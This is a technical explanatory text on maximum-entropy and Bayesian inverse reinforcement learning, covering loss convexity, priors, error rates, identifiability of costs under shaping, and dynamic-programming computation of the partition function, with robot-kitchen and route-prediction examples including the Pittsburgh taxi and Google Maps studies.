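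The log-likelihood is concave, so its negative is convex. Ziebart and colleagues call the log-likelihood "convex" while maximising it, as do Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The slip doesn't affect their algorithms.

When chance affects the outcome, convexity depends on which model of the person the learner fits. Under the 2008 approximation the loss stays convex, because the probabilities of chance events do not involve θ. For a person who follows the soft Bellman equations, the negative log-probability of the actions in one demonstration is

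Σ c(s_t,a_t) + V(s₁) + Σ [V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]]

where each expectation is over the next state, given the current state and action. The terms in brackets measure luck, or how much better the next state turned out than the person could have expected. With deterministic dynamics they are zero and V(s₁) = log Z, which gives back the original loss. With random dynamics they generally destroy convexity, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved.

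The loss can be non-convex in θ. Suppose a person can stop at no cost or accept a coin flip. Heads ends the task at no cost, and tails gives them a choice between an option that costs θ and one that costs −θ. The flip is more attractive the further θ is from zero in either direction, because one of the two options then has a more negative cost. Suppose the person accepts and the coin lands heads. The model gives acceptance a probability of 59 per cent at θ = 0 and 82 per cent at both θ = 3 and θ = −3. The loss therefore peaks at θ = 0 and falls in both directions. This demonstration doesn't indicate the sign of θ, because the person would have chosen between the two options only after tails.

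The luck terms average to zero over many demonstrations. Leaving them out makes the loss convex again, and its gradient is again f̄ − E_θ[f]. Maximum causal entropy minimises this loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that maximum causal entropy agrees with maximum likelihood when data are unlimited, and on any dataset when the dynamics are deterministic.

Neural-network costs lose convexity even without chance. The gradient keeps its form, with the derivative of the cost in place of the features:

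∇ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ ∇c_θ(τᵢ) − E_θ[∇c_θ(τ)]

But the cost is now nonlinear in the parameters, and its curvature can have either sign. Even replacing θ with a product of two weights, w₁w₂, makes the loss non-convex. The loss is then 0.84 at both w₁ = w₂ = 1.38 and w₁ = w₂ = −1.38, but 1.10 halfway between them, where both weights are zero. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at the midpoint is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

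### Regularisation as a prior

Matching the demonstrated averages exactly is a mistake when those averages come from a few demonstrations. Dudík (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation and Modeling Geographic Distributions of Species*, notes that maximum entropy is formally equivalent to maximum likelihood and likely to overfit small datasets. Overfitting remains a concern with large datasets if the model grows with them. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a model of route preferences for Google Maps with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips, or more than three parameters per trip.

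The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large weights. Minimising the penalised loss gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the most probable θ given the demonstrations and a prior distribution over θ. A squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and a penalty on absolute values to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

A Gaussian prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 assumes that closeness probably doesn't matter much. Under this prior, the estimate of θ is 0.24 after one demonstration of the middle path, 1.13 after ten and 1.78 after a hundred. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but with few demonstrations it can make the robot choose the wrong path. At θ = 0.24 the near path has the lowest cost, so a robot that has seen only one demonstration of the middle path carries the coffee right past the laptop.

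The absolute-value penalty also corresponds to matching the demonstrated features only approximately. Ziebart and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Dudík and Schapire showing that if each expected feature only has to come within a tolerance εᵢ of its demonstrated average, the maximum-entropy solution minimises the usual loss plus Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|. With a tolerance of 0.05, expected closeness in the mug example may be as high as 0.45, and θ falls from 1.905 to 1.55. With a tolerance above 0.28, θ is zero, because expected closeness is within the tolerance even when the model gives closeness no weight. A feature whose average is poorly estimated from the demonstrations should get a wide tolerance, and therefore a heavy penalty. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) extended the correspondence to general convex penalties.

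### Keeping the whole posterior

A MAP estimate uses a prior but still returns a single θ. The Bayesian alternative keeps the full posterior distribution:

p(θ | τ₁, …, τ_n) ∝ p(θ) Π p(τᵢ | θ)

Suppose θ can only be 0.5, 1.5 or 3, the values at which the near, middle and wide paths respectively are cheapest, and that all three are equally probable beforehand. Repeated demonstrations of the middle path change the probabilities as follows:

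| Demonstrations | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 31.1% | 35.5% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 55.6% | 29.5% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Repeated demonstrations of the middle path are informative under the Boltzmann model, though they weren't when the person was assumed to be perfect, because a noisy person with θ = 0.5 or θ = 3 would have strayed from that path more often. But the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1.905 after either one demonstration or a hundred, so it doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

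Ramachandran and Amir proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot should plan with the posterior mean of the reward to minimise expected cost. In the second kitchen, using the mean instead of the most probable value can reverse the decision. After one demonstration, the most probable value of θ is 1.5. The direct route is better at both 1.5 and 0.5, which have a combined probability of 67 per cent. But the posterior mean is 1.69, just above the value at which the routes tie, so the robot should take the detour. The direct route costs 0.8 more than the detour if θ is 3, but saves only 0.1 if θ is 1.5.

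The same paper recommends the posterior mean over the MAP estimate for recovering the reward itself, because the posterior often has several peaks and the highest may be unrepresentative. It also shows that Ng and Russell's original algorithm amounts to a MAP estimate with a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known. The prior can encode knowledge of the task, for example that most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones.

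Computing the posterior requires sampling. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring reward functions on a grid and accepts or rejects each move based on the ratio of their posterior probabilities. To save computation, it replans only when a move changes the optimal policy. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered rewards and policies with smaller errors than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The simulated experts were deliberately imperfect, which suits a method that allows for mistakes.

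However, their derivation wrongly treats the normaliser of the likelihood as a constant that cancels in the ratio, when it depends on the reward. Without the normaliser, the posterior increases with any change to the reward that makes the observed actions more valuable, even if it makes every other action more valuable too. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward function would assign the maximum allowed reward to every state. Their proof of the sampler's fast convergence also omits the normaliser. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the likelihood correctly, with a sum over the available actions in each state.

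Later samplers require less planning. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a method that samples mainly over action values and then converts them to rewards. It scales better than PolicyWalk and works with continuous states. Variational methods avoid sampling by fitting a distribution from a family chosen in advance, but the fitted distribution can misstate the uncertainty. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the posterior to decide which demonstration to request next, tried one such method and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for this.

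### How the error falls with more demonstrations

The learner sees the demonstrations only through their average features, so its accuracy depends first on how well n demonstrations pin those averages down. Ziebart and colleagues appeal to a standard argument. If each of K features lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that any one average is off by more than ε, and adding up these chances covers all K. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within

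ε = √( log(2K/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. Getting 95 features to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 410 demonstrations, and ten times as many features would take only about 530. Abbeel and Ng's earlier bound grows as K log K. The Pittsburgh model had 22 features and roughly 1,850 training trips, which gives a tolerance of about 0.04 of each feature's range. That figure assumes independent trips, though, and 25 drivers made all of them.

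These bounds concern features, and the weights can be much less certain. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse the weights directly, using the convex loss. For large n, standard theory predicts that

E[(θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ⋆)] ≈ d⋆/n

Here θ̂ is the estimate, θ⋆ is the best-fitting value with unlimited data and H is the Hessian at θ⋆. The effective dimension d⋆ equals the number of weights when the dynamics are deterministic, β is 1 and the person follows the model. The paper's main theorem gives a bound of this kind for finite n, up to unspecified constants. It also shows that the divergence between the person's trajectory distribution and the learned one approaches its smallest achievable value at a rate of 1/n. Earlier analyses had obtained a rate of 1/√n for the corresponding excess loss. Cutting the excess to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations at that rate, but only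 ten times as many at a rate of 1/n.

The 1/n rate for the weights applies to the squared error, so halving the error itself takes four times as many demonstrations. In the mug example H is 0.136, so the typical error in θ is about 2.7/√n. If the true θ is 1.905, it takes about 500 demonstrations to put the estimate two standard errors above the tie at 1.67. If the person had β = 5 and the learner knew this, about 70 would be enough, because the person's choices would depend more closely on the costs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that, with deterministic dynamics and a person who follows the model, no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate by more than logarithmic factors.

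The theorem assumes independent demonstrations, a linear cost with bounded features and weights, and a Hessian with positive curvature in every direction, so that any change in the weights changes the model's behaviour. It also needs n to exceed a threshold that rises as the curvature weakens. It does not require the demonstrations to cover every state, or the person to follow the Boltzmann model. If the person departs from the model, the estimate still converges to θ⋆ at the same rate, but θ⋆ may not describe their preferences, and more demonstrations will not correct this.

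Fitting a policy directly to the expert's actions can achieve the same rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that gives an error proportional to d/n for a policy with d parameters, provided the policy class contains the expert's policy. Inferring a cost needs fewer demonstrations only when a few weights describe the cost but the resulting policy is hard to write down.

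## What the likelihood leaves undetermined

Even if the person follows the Boltzmann model exactly and the robot has unlimited demonstrations, the robot can determine only the probability of each available trajectory. Many different cost functions give the same probabilities, so it cannot identify the person's cost function from more demonstrations of the same task.

### Constants and potentials

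Adding the same amount to the cost of every trajectory doesn't change the likelihood, but adding a constant to the cost of every *step* does if trajectories vary in length. If one route takes 10 steps and another 15, an extra 0.1 per step adds 1.0 to the first and 1.5 to the second. At β = 1, the odds of taking the longer route over the shorter one fall by about 40 per cent.

A larger family of changes also leaves behaviour alone. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 under the name *potential-based shaping*. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and shaping replaces the cost of each step from s to s′ with

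c′(s,a,s′) = c(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes: each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If every trajectory starts in the same state and Φ is zero wherever a trajectory can end, then every trajectory's cost changes by −Φ(s₀) and the probabilities stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a constant added to every step as a special case, in which Φ is the same everywhere. (This needs γ below 1, since otherwise the two terms cancel.)

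An ordinary list of features can also include a shaping term. Suppose the mug task has a third feature that adds up the changes in the mug's height from step to step. The total is the final height minus the starting height, which is the same for all three paths. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of that feature's weight.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which costs fit a given policy when the person follows the soft Bellman equations. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one cost then produces the observed policy π and has v as its soft value:

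c(s,a) = −(1/β) log π(a|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s)

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 costs to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add to one. That leaves 100 free values, one per state.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the cost of an action −log π(a|s) when β = 1. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It fits the demonstrations perfectly but contains no information beyond the policy itself.

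### The scale of the cost and β

The trade-off between β and the units of cost also applies to the estimated weights. Both weights in the mug example can now vary, with w₁ for length and w₂ for closeness. Ten demonstrations split 2, 6 and 2 over the near, middle and wide paths. With two free weights and three paths, the model can match these shares exactly.

The near and wide paths are equally common, so they must cost the same: w₁ + w₂ = 2.5w₁, which gives w₂ = 1.5w₁. The middle path then costs 2.1w₁, or 0.4w₁ less than the others. It is three times as common as each of them, so

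0.4βw₁ = log 3, and so w₁ = 2.75/β and w₂ = 4.12/β

At β = 1 the weights are 2.75 and 4.12. At β = 2 they are 1.37 and 2.06. The ratio between the weights is 1.5 in both cases, and all the predictions are the same. We therefore can't tell from the demonstrations whether a person cares a great deal about laptops and chooses carelessly, or cares half as much and chooses more consistently, with β twice as large.

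Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set β to 1 "without loss of generality". This is correct as long as every weight can be rescaled to compensate. But holding the length weight at 1 fixes the scale, so the estimate of θ depends on the assumed β, as it did for a single demonstration of the middle path. The ten demonstrations give an estimate of 1.62 at β = 1 and 1.43 at β = 5.

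With one weight held fixed, the ten demonstrations are enough to estimate β as well. The best fit is β = 2.75 and θ = 1.5, which is the earlier solution in different units. (A low fitted β need not mean a careless person, since it can also be a sign that the cost lacks a feature.)

The scale of the fitted weights depends on the value chosen for β, which is a convention. The scale doesn't affect which path is cheapest, but it can once a designer adds a cost of their own. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 1 to the middle path because it crosses a doorway. With the weights fitted at β = 1, the middle path was 1.10 cheaper than the next cheapest, so it remains the cheapest. With the weights fitted at β = 2, it was only 0.55 cheaper, so the robot now takes another path.

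### Demonstrations that send the weights to infinity

If both weights are free, a single demonstration of the middle path has no maximum-likelihood estimate. At a finite optimum, the model's average features would equal those of the middle path, 1.5 and 0.4. But the middle path is a corner of the triangle that the three paths form in the plane of the two features, so the averages can match its features only if the model gives it a probability of exactly 1, which is impossible with finite weights.

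The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the weights grow. At β = 1, weights of 10 and 15 give the middle path a probability of 96.5 per cent, and weights of 20 and 30 give it 99.9 per cent. The ratio need not be 1.5. Weights of 100 and 100 give over 99.99 per cent, and the probability approaches 1 as the weights grow at any fixed ratio strictly between 0.83 and 2.5. This is the range that perfect optimality allowed, apart from its end points. A hundred demonstrations of the middle path give the same result, because the average features stay at the corner.

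Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, where they call such data *separable*. Adding one demonstration of the near path does not solve it. The average then lies on an edge of the triangle, and the weights grow without limit at a ratio of 0.83 as the probability of the wide path approaches zero. The estimates are finite only when the average lies strictly inside the triangle, as it does for the ten demonstrations. Divergence is especially likely in tasks with many features and few demonstrations, because a demonstration can be extreme in more directions.

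In practice an optimiser returns large weights whose size depends on when it stopped. A penalty on the weights gives a definite answer, but it also determines their size and can distort their ratio. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on each weight, one demonstration of the middle path gives weights of 0.14 and 0.09. Their ratio is 0.63, and at that ratio the near path has the lowest cost.

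### When the ambiguity matters

Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on what the robot will do with the cost. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the ambiguity as harmless for a given use if costs that would produce the same demonstrations always lead to the same result in that use.

If the Boltzmann model is correct, every cost function that fits the demonstrations ranks policies correctly in the environment where the person gave them, so it can be used for planning there. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, a positive scale factor and *S′-redistribution*, which changes the rewards of individual outcomes but preserves the expected reward of each action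 in each state. A correct Boltzmann model leaves only these differences undetermined.

A new environment can fail the test badly. Suppose a driver at a junction turns left 10 per cent of the time, towards a ferry, and right 90 per cent of the time, towards a long road. Both columns of costs below reproduce these choices at β = 1:

| Step | True cost | −log π |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 2.30 |
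| Take the ferry | 3.2 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 0.11 |
| Drive the long road | 1.0 | 0 |

Going left costs 2.2 more than going right in both columns. The columns differ by shaping, with potentials of 3.2 at the ferry, 1.0 on the long road and 0.9 at the junction. The driver dislikes ferries, but in the second column this dislike appears as a cost of turning left. The demonstrations can't rule this out because the driver had no choice to make at the ferry, so the driver's behavior there gives no information about its cost.

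Suppose roadworks swap the destinations, so that a left turn leads to the long road. The driver then turns left, but a robot that plans with the second column turns right and takes the ferry.

This failure is consistent with the 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. In their theorem, the shaping term depends on the state the driver reaches, so the term changes when the roads do and still cancels. The second column instead attaches a fixed cost to the turn itself, calculated from where the turn led on the old roads. Rawat and Rust describe the same effect, in which rewards that fit equally well under the old dynamics predict different behaviour under new ones.

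Recording costs by destination only partly solves the problem. In the old town, no left turn ended on the long road, so the demonstrations don't constrain the cost of one that does. Skalse and colleagues include arbitrary changes to impossible transitions under S′-redistribution for this reason. Some adversarial methods fit the reward and the potential as separate functions, but Yu and colleagues note that these methods recover the true reward, up to a constant, only under suitable assumptions.

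An arbitrary weight can affect what the robot does when it has new choices, even if the dynamics stay the same. In the mug example, the weight on height was arbitrary, which is harmless while every path ends at the same height. If the next kitchen has both a low table and a high shelf, that weight can determine where the robot puts the mug.

### What other environments and discount factors add

Observing the driver in both towns would rule out the second column, which predicts mostly right turns after the swap. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two people share a cost but face sufficiently different dynamics, or discount the future differently, their policies together determine the cost up to an added constant.

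A different discount factor helps because shaping cancels for only one value of γ. For example, lowering the cost of one step by 5 and raising the cost of the next by 5/0.9, or about 5.56, has no net effect for someone with γ = 0.9. Someone with γ = 0.5 discounts the later increase to 2.78, so their total discounted cost for that course of action falls by 2.22 and their choices change.

The proof uses the formula above to write the cost in terms of each person's policy and soft values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every state-action pair, with two unknown values for every state. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* states the condition for failure in terms of potentials.

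According to that 2022 paper, the cost stays ambiguous if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same reward as shaping it with another potential in the second.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. The matrix of the linear system must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is one less than 2|S| because no observation of behaviour can determine the constant. In 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held on a 100-cell grid with two environments that differed only in whether moves went astray 40 or 20 per cent of the time.

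When people differ only in their discount factor, recovering the cost requires actions with sufficiently varied effects. Formally, if a function of the next state has the same expected value under every action, in every state, it must be constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition lets an observer recover the cost from a single person if the cost is known to depend only on the state.

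A deadline can also help determine the cost, because people act differently as it approaches. Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations with a fixed time limit can determine a cost that does not change over time, provided the final cost is known. Whether they do depends on which moves are possible. If a robot on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step, the colour of its square alternates whatever it does, so nobody could detect an extra cost for white squares. If the robot may also wait in its starting corner, the colours no longer have to alternate, and a time limit of 15 steps is enough to determine the cost on an ordinary board.

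Some costs cannot be inferred however many people the robot observes. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with an *exogenous* variable, one that evolves independently of the person's actions and the other variables. For example, a driver may hate rain, but no route changes the weather, so the dislike adds the same cost to every route.

A robot can often plan well in a new environment without knowing the full cost. Rolland and colleagues gave an exact condition for this, which amounts to requiring that watching someone in that environment would add no information about the cost. In their test on a grid with random wind, demonstrations from four experts, each facing a different distribution of wind directions, did not determine the reward. The reward recovered from them still produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced.

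Restricting the form of the cost also helps to determine it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, two environments were not enough to determine the reward, because the relevant matrix had rank 552 and needed rank 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments determined it exactly. This result depends on those three features being the right ones.

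Econometricians often fix the cost of one action in every state instead. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues on serialised fiction, in which readers can always stop and receive a known payoff of zero. Such an assumption can be wrong without the observed choices showing it, because the model fits them perfectly either way. In the driving example, assuming that the ferry and the long road both cost nothing gives the misleading column, apart from a constant at the junction.

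All these theorems assume that the policies are known exactly. With finite data, if two environments barely differ, the resulting system of equations greatly magnifies small errors, and Cao and colleagues warn that this determines whether the result is usable in practice. The theorems also assume that β is known. If β is unknown but the same everywhere, the scale of the cost remains undetermined in every environment, because each policy depends only on the product of β and the cost.

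### Returning the whole set of compatible costs

Another response to the ambiguity is to report every cost that fits. Cao and colleagues' formula already describes this set for a person who follows the soft Bellman equations. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build a *feasible reward set* without a Boltzmann model. They assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance, and keep the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within his or her limit.

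In the mug example, with the length weight again fixed at 1, suppose one person takes the middle path, and its cost is known to be within 0.1 of the lowest. Then θ lies between 0.67 and 2.75. A second person takes the wide path, whose cost is known only to be within 0.5 of the lowest, so θ must be at least 1.25. Both conditions hold when θ is between 1.25 and 2.75. In the second kitchen, the routes tie at θ = 1.67, so some values in this range favour the detour and others favour the other route. The robot can detect that the demonstrations do not determine which route is better and ask for another demonstration. If the routes tied at θ = 1, every value in the range would favour the detour, and the robot could take it without asking.

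Kim and colleagues proved that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and gave conditions under which it shrinks. One sufficient condition is strict. To meet it when earlier demonstrators covered 50 state-action pairs, a new one who spends 10 per cent of their time elsewhere must be within 0.002 of optimal, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add to 1. The method can also exclude the true reward if a limit is set too low.

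Normalising the rewards in this way removes the scale ambiguity, but a constant reward always stays in the set because it makes all behaviour optimal. A robot that needs a single reward to plan with must still choose one, and Kim and colleagues add criteria to avoid uninformative choices. They also constructed datasets on which their set comes arbitrarily close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal, while a maximum-entropy estimate with a fixed β for each demonstrator stays a constant distance away. The demonstrators in that comparison need not follow the Boltzmann model, so the error comes from a wrong model of the person as well as from ambiguity in the cost.

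## Computing the partition function without sampling

The partition function Z is hard to compute because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. A robot that can move in four directions has over a trillion sequences of 20 moves. For an arm whose seven joints each need a value at 50 time steps, Z is an integral over 350 dimensions, and even a crude grid with ten values per dimension has 10^350 points. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, call deriving Z the "most daunting task" of the maximum-entropy method in high-dimensional continuous problems.

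If a computer can list all the states, dynamic programming can compute the partition function without visiting each trajectory separately. If the cost is smooth, we can estimate the partition function's integral by using a Gaussian approximation near each demonstration.

### The backward and forward passes

Dynamic programming works here because trajectories share parts. Two routes that meet at a junction have the same options from there on, so one number per junction can summarise everything that follows. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the method for a driver with a known start and destination.

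The backward pass computes Z(s), the sum of e^(−cost) over all paths from state s to the destination. It sets Z to 1 at the destination and works backwards:

Z(s) = Σ e^(−cost of road) · Z(next state), summing over the roads out of s

The logarithm of Z(s) is the soft value V(s) from the soft Bellman equations. The forward pass computes F(s), the same kind of sum over all paths from the start to s. It sets F to 1 at the start and works forwards along the roads into each state. Together they give the expected number of times the driver uses each road:

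D(road from s to s′) = F(s) · e^(−cost of road) · Z(s′) / Z(start)

The numerator adds up every complete route that uses the road.

Take the earlier map with three equal routes from A to B. The shared road costs 1 and leads to a fork, two roads costing 1 each run from the fork to B, and a direct road costs 2. The backward pass gives

Z(B) = 1

Z(fork) = e^(−1) + e^(−1) = 2e^(−1) ≈ 0.736

Z(A) = e^(−1) · 2e^(−1) + e^(−2) = 3e^(−2) ≈ 0.406

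The forward pass gives F(A) = 1 and F(fork) = e^(−1). The expected uses are then

shared road: 1 · e^(−1) · 2e^(−1) / 3e^(−2) = 2/3

each road from the fork: e^(−1) · e^(−1) · 1 / 3e^(−2) = 1/3

direct road: 1 · e^(−2) · 1 / 3e^(−2) = 1/3

Each route gets a probability of 1/3, with no label bias. If we multiply each road's expected uses by its features and add up the results, we get E_θ[f], the gradient term that seemed to require summing over every trajectory.

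Listing three routes would have been just as easy, but the number of routes can grow much faster than the number of roads. Twenty forks in a row, each with two roads to the next, make over a million routes out of only 40 roads, and each pass handles each road once.

In practice, programs store log Z(s) rather than Z(s). If cost is travel time in seconds, a 14-minute drive contributes e^(−840) to Z(s), which rounds to zero in standard 64-bit arithmetic. Snoswell and colleagues recommend the identity log Σ e^(x) = m + log Σ e^(x − m), where m is the largest x, because it keeps the exponentials within range.

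### Loops can make the sum infinite

A map with loops has infinitely many paths, since a driver can always go round the block again. Suppose a driver near home can finish the trip at a cost of 1 or first circle either of two blocks, at a cost of c per circuit. The sum over all paths is

Z = e^(−1) · (1 + 2e^(−c) + (2e^(−c))² + …)

Z is finite only if 2e^(−c) is below 1, so c must be above log 2, or about 0.69. At c = 0.5, every circuit has a positive cost, but Z is infinite because the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink. The model can predict odd behavior even when Z is finite. At c = 1, it predicts that the driver will make an average of 2.8 pointless circuits before going home.

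*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg et al., 2024) proves the general condition for the loss to be finite. It uses a matrix that contains e^(−cost) for each road, leaving out the destination. The loss is finite if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1, and infinite if it is above 1. (The main text states this the wrong way round, but the proof in the appendix is clear.) In the example, the matrix is the single number 2e^(−c). For linear costs, the weights that keep the largest eigenvalue below 1 form a convex set.

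Ziebart and colleagues noted that the best-fitting weights always give a finite Z when the demonstrations reach their destinations, but gradient descent may pass through weights that make Z infinite. Barnes and colleagues saw large jumps in the loss when costs came close to zero, and controlled them by choosing starting values and step sizes carefully. Limiting path length also keeps Z finite, though the answer then depends on the limit.

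### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues first tested the method on a large scale with the Pittsburgh taxi trips. They recorded the 25 drivers for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, then matched the GPS traces to a road network and cut them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips.

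The network had over 300,000 road segments, which were the states, and 900,000 possible transitions at intersections. Twenty-two features recorded how many miles of a route fell into each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and how many turns of each kind it contained. Every destination needs its own backward pass, but Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights were the same for all destinations, so they used every trip to estimate a single set of weights.

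They then predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination:

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level weights, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Trajectory-level | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

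The trajectory-level model was best on every measure, and its advantages were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. It gave a typical route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-level model did (e^1.06, where 1.06 is the gap in log probability). It is unclear whether these were training or withheld routes, because the paper's text refers to training trips and the table's caption refers to withheld ones.

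Ziebart and colleagues also normalised over a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of every path. This was faster and kept most loops out. Shrinking the class raises the probability of every route still in it, so if the log probabilities in the table use the restricted class, part of the trajectory-level model's advantage on that measure may come from the restriction. Ziebart and colleagues do not say how large the class was. Barnes and colleagues describe the approach as reranking about five candidate routes from a mapping service, and rejected it for their own work because the driver's actual route is often missing from such a short list.

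No model of this kind could have matched every trip, because the 22 features described the roads and not the weather or the time of day. Both can affect which route a person chooses. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the same team asked 21 students to choose among labelled routes in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. For one familiar pair of endpoints, only six students chose the same route in all six situations.

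### Exact gradients for paths of different lengths

The passes above are exact when each action has only one possible outcome and the sum covers all paths to a fixed destination. Snoswell and colleagues showed that the algorithm Ziebart and colleagues published for environments with random outcomes is not exact, and Ziebart confirmed this to them.

The error occurs because the published backward pass gives lucky outcomes the extra weight they have under the 2008 approximation, while the forward pass uses the true probabilities.

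Suppose every action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and each visit to the second state costs 1. Under the 2008 approximation, the probability of being in the costly state at any given step is e^(−1)/(1 + e^(−1)), or 27 per cent. The published forward pass gives 50 per cent whatever the cost, so its gradient does not match the likelihood. The probability in the real environment is also 50 per cent, since the person has no influence over the outcome. Snoswell and colleagues used a general version of this example in their proof. Their exact algorithm computes the 2008 approximation correctly, so it still overestimates the chance of lucky outcomes.

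The algorithm also handles demonstrations of different lengths. Its forward pass sums over all trajectories of each length up to L, the length of the longest demonstration, and Z is the total of these sums. The basic version needs separate backward calculations for every length, so its running time grows with L². Snoswell and colleagues reduced this to L by padding. They add a dummy state that a trajectory can enter at any time with zero cost but cannot leave. Every demonstration can then continue in the dummy state until it has L steps, so one backward pass is enough for all of them. Padding made the program about ten times faster on a 16-state problem and about a hundred times faster on a larger one.

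The 16-state problem, FrozenLake, is a slippery grid on which moves often go in an unintended direction. From 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm learned rewards with an average error of 55.2, compared with 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for a 2010 revision. The error is the true value lost by planning with the learned reward, summed over all states. It fell to zero when Snoswell and colleagues removed the demonstrations that had failed to reach the goal. Those failures were due to chance, since even an optimal policy reaches the goal only about 82 per cent of the time. A model that overestimates the chance of lucky outcomes would fit better without them.

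Snoswell and colleagues also trained on 13,551 taxi trips in Porto and tested on another 5,808, using a road network of 292,604 segments. Their algorithm predicted routes better than a shortest-path rule, while the 2008 algorithm did about as badly as random weights. Their proof does not explain this result, because turns on a road map are deterministic. The two algorithms also treat starting points and path lengths differently, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these differences.

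### Routing for Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied the method to a worldwide road network with about 200 million states, using 110 million training trips and 360 million parameters. Training took 1.4 years of GPU time. The learned costs predicted 49.6 per cent of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8 per cent for Google's hand-tuned costs, which combine travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. This was a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. The relative gain for mopeds and scooters was 24.1 per cent, though the data for these vehicles did not cover the whole world.

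To make the computation feasible, they divided the world into regions and fitted a separate cost function in each. They also merged any road segment that had only one exit into the next segment, which is exact for linear costs but not for neural networks. Merging segments and changing how the program stored busy junctions together made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy.

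Barnes and colleagues also started the backward pass closer to the final values. The usual version starts at zero everywhere except at the destination, and needs many updates before distant roads have nonzero values. They instead started each Z(s) at e^(−cost of the best route from s), which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. On the map with three routes, Z(A) would start at e^(−2), or 0.135, and rise to 0.406. This made training 16 per cent faster without changing the model.

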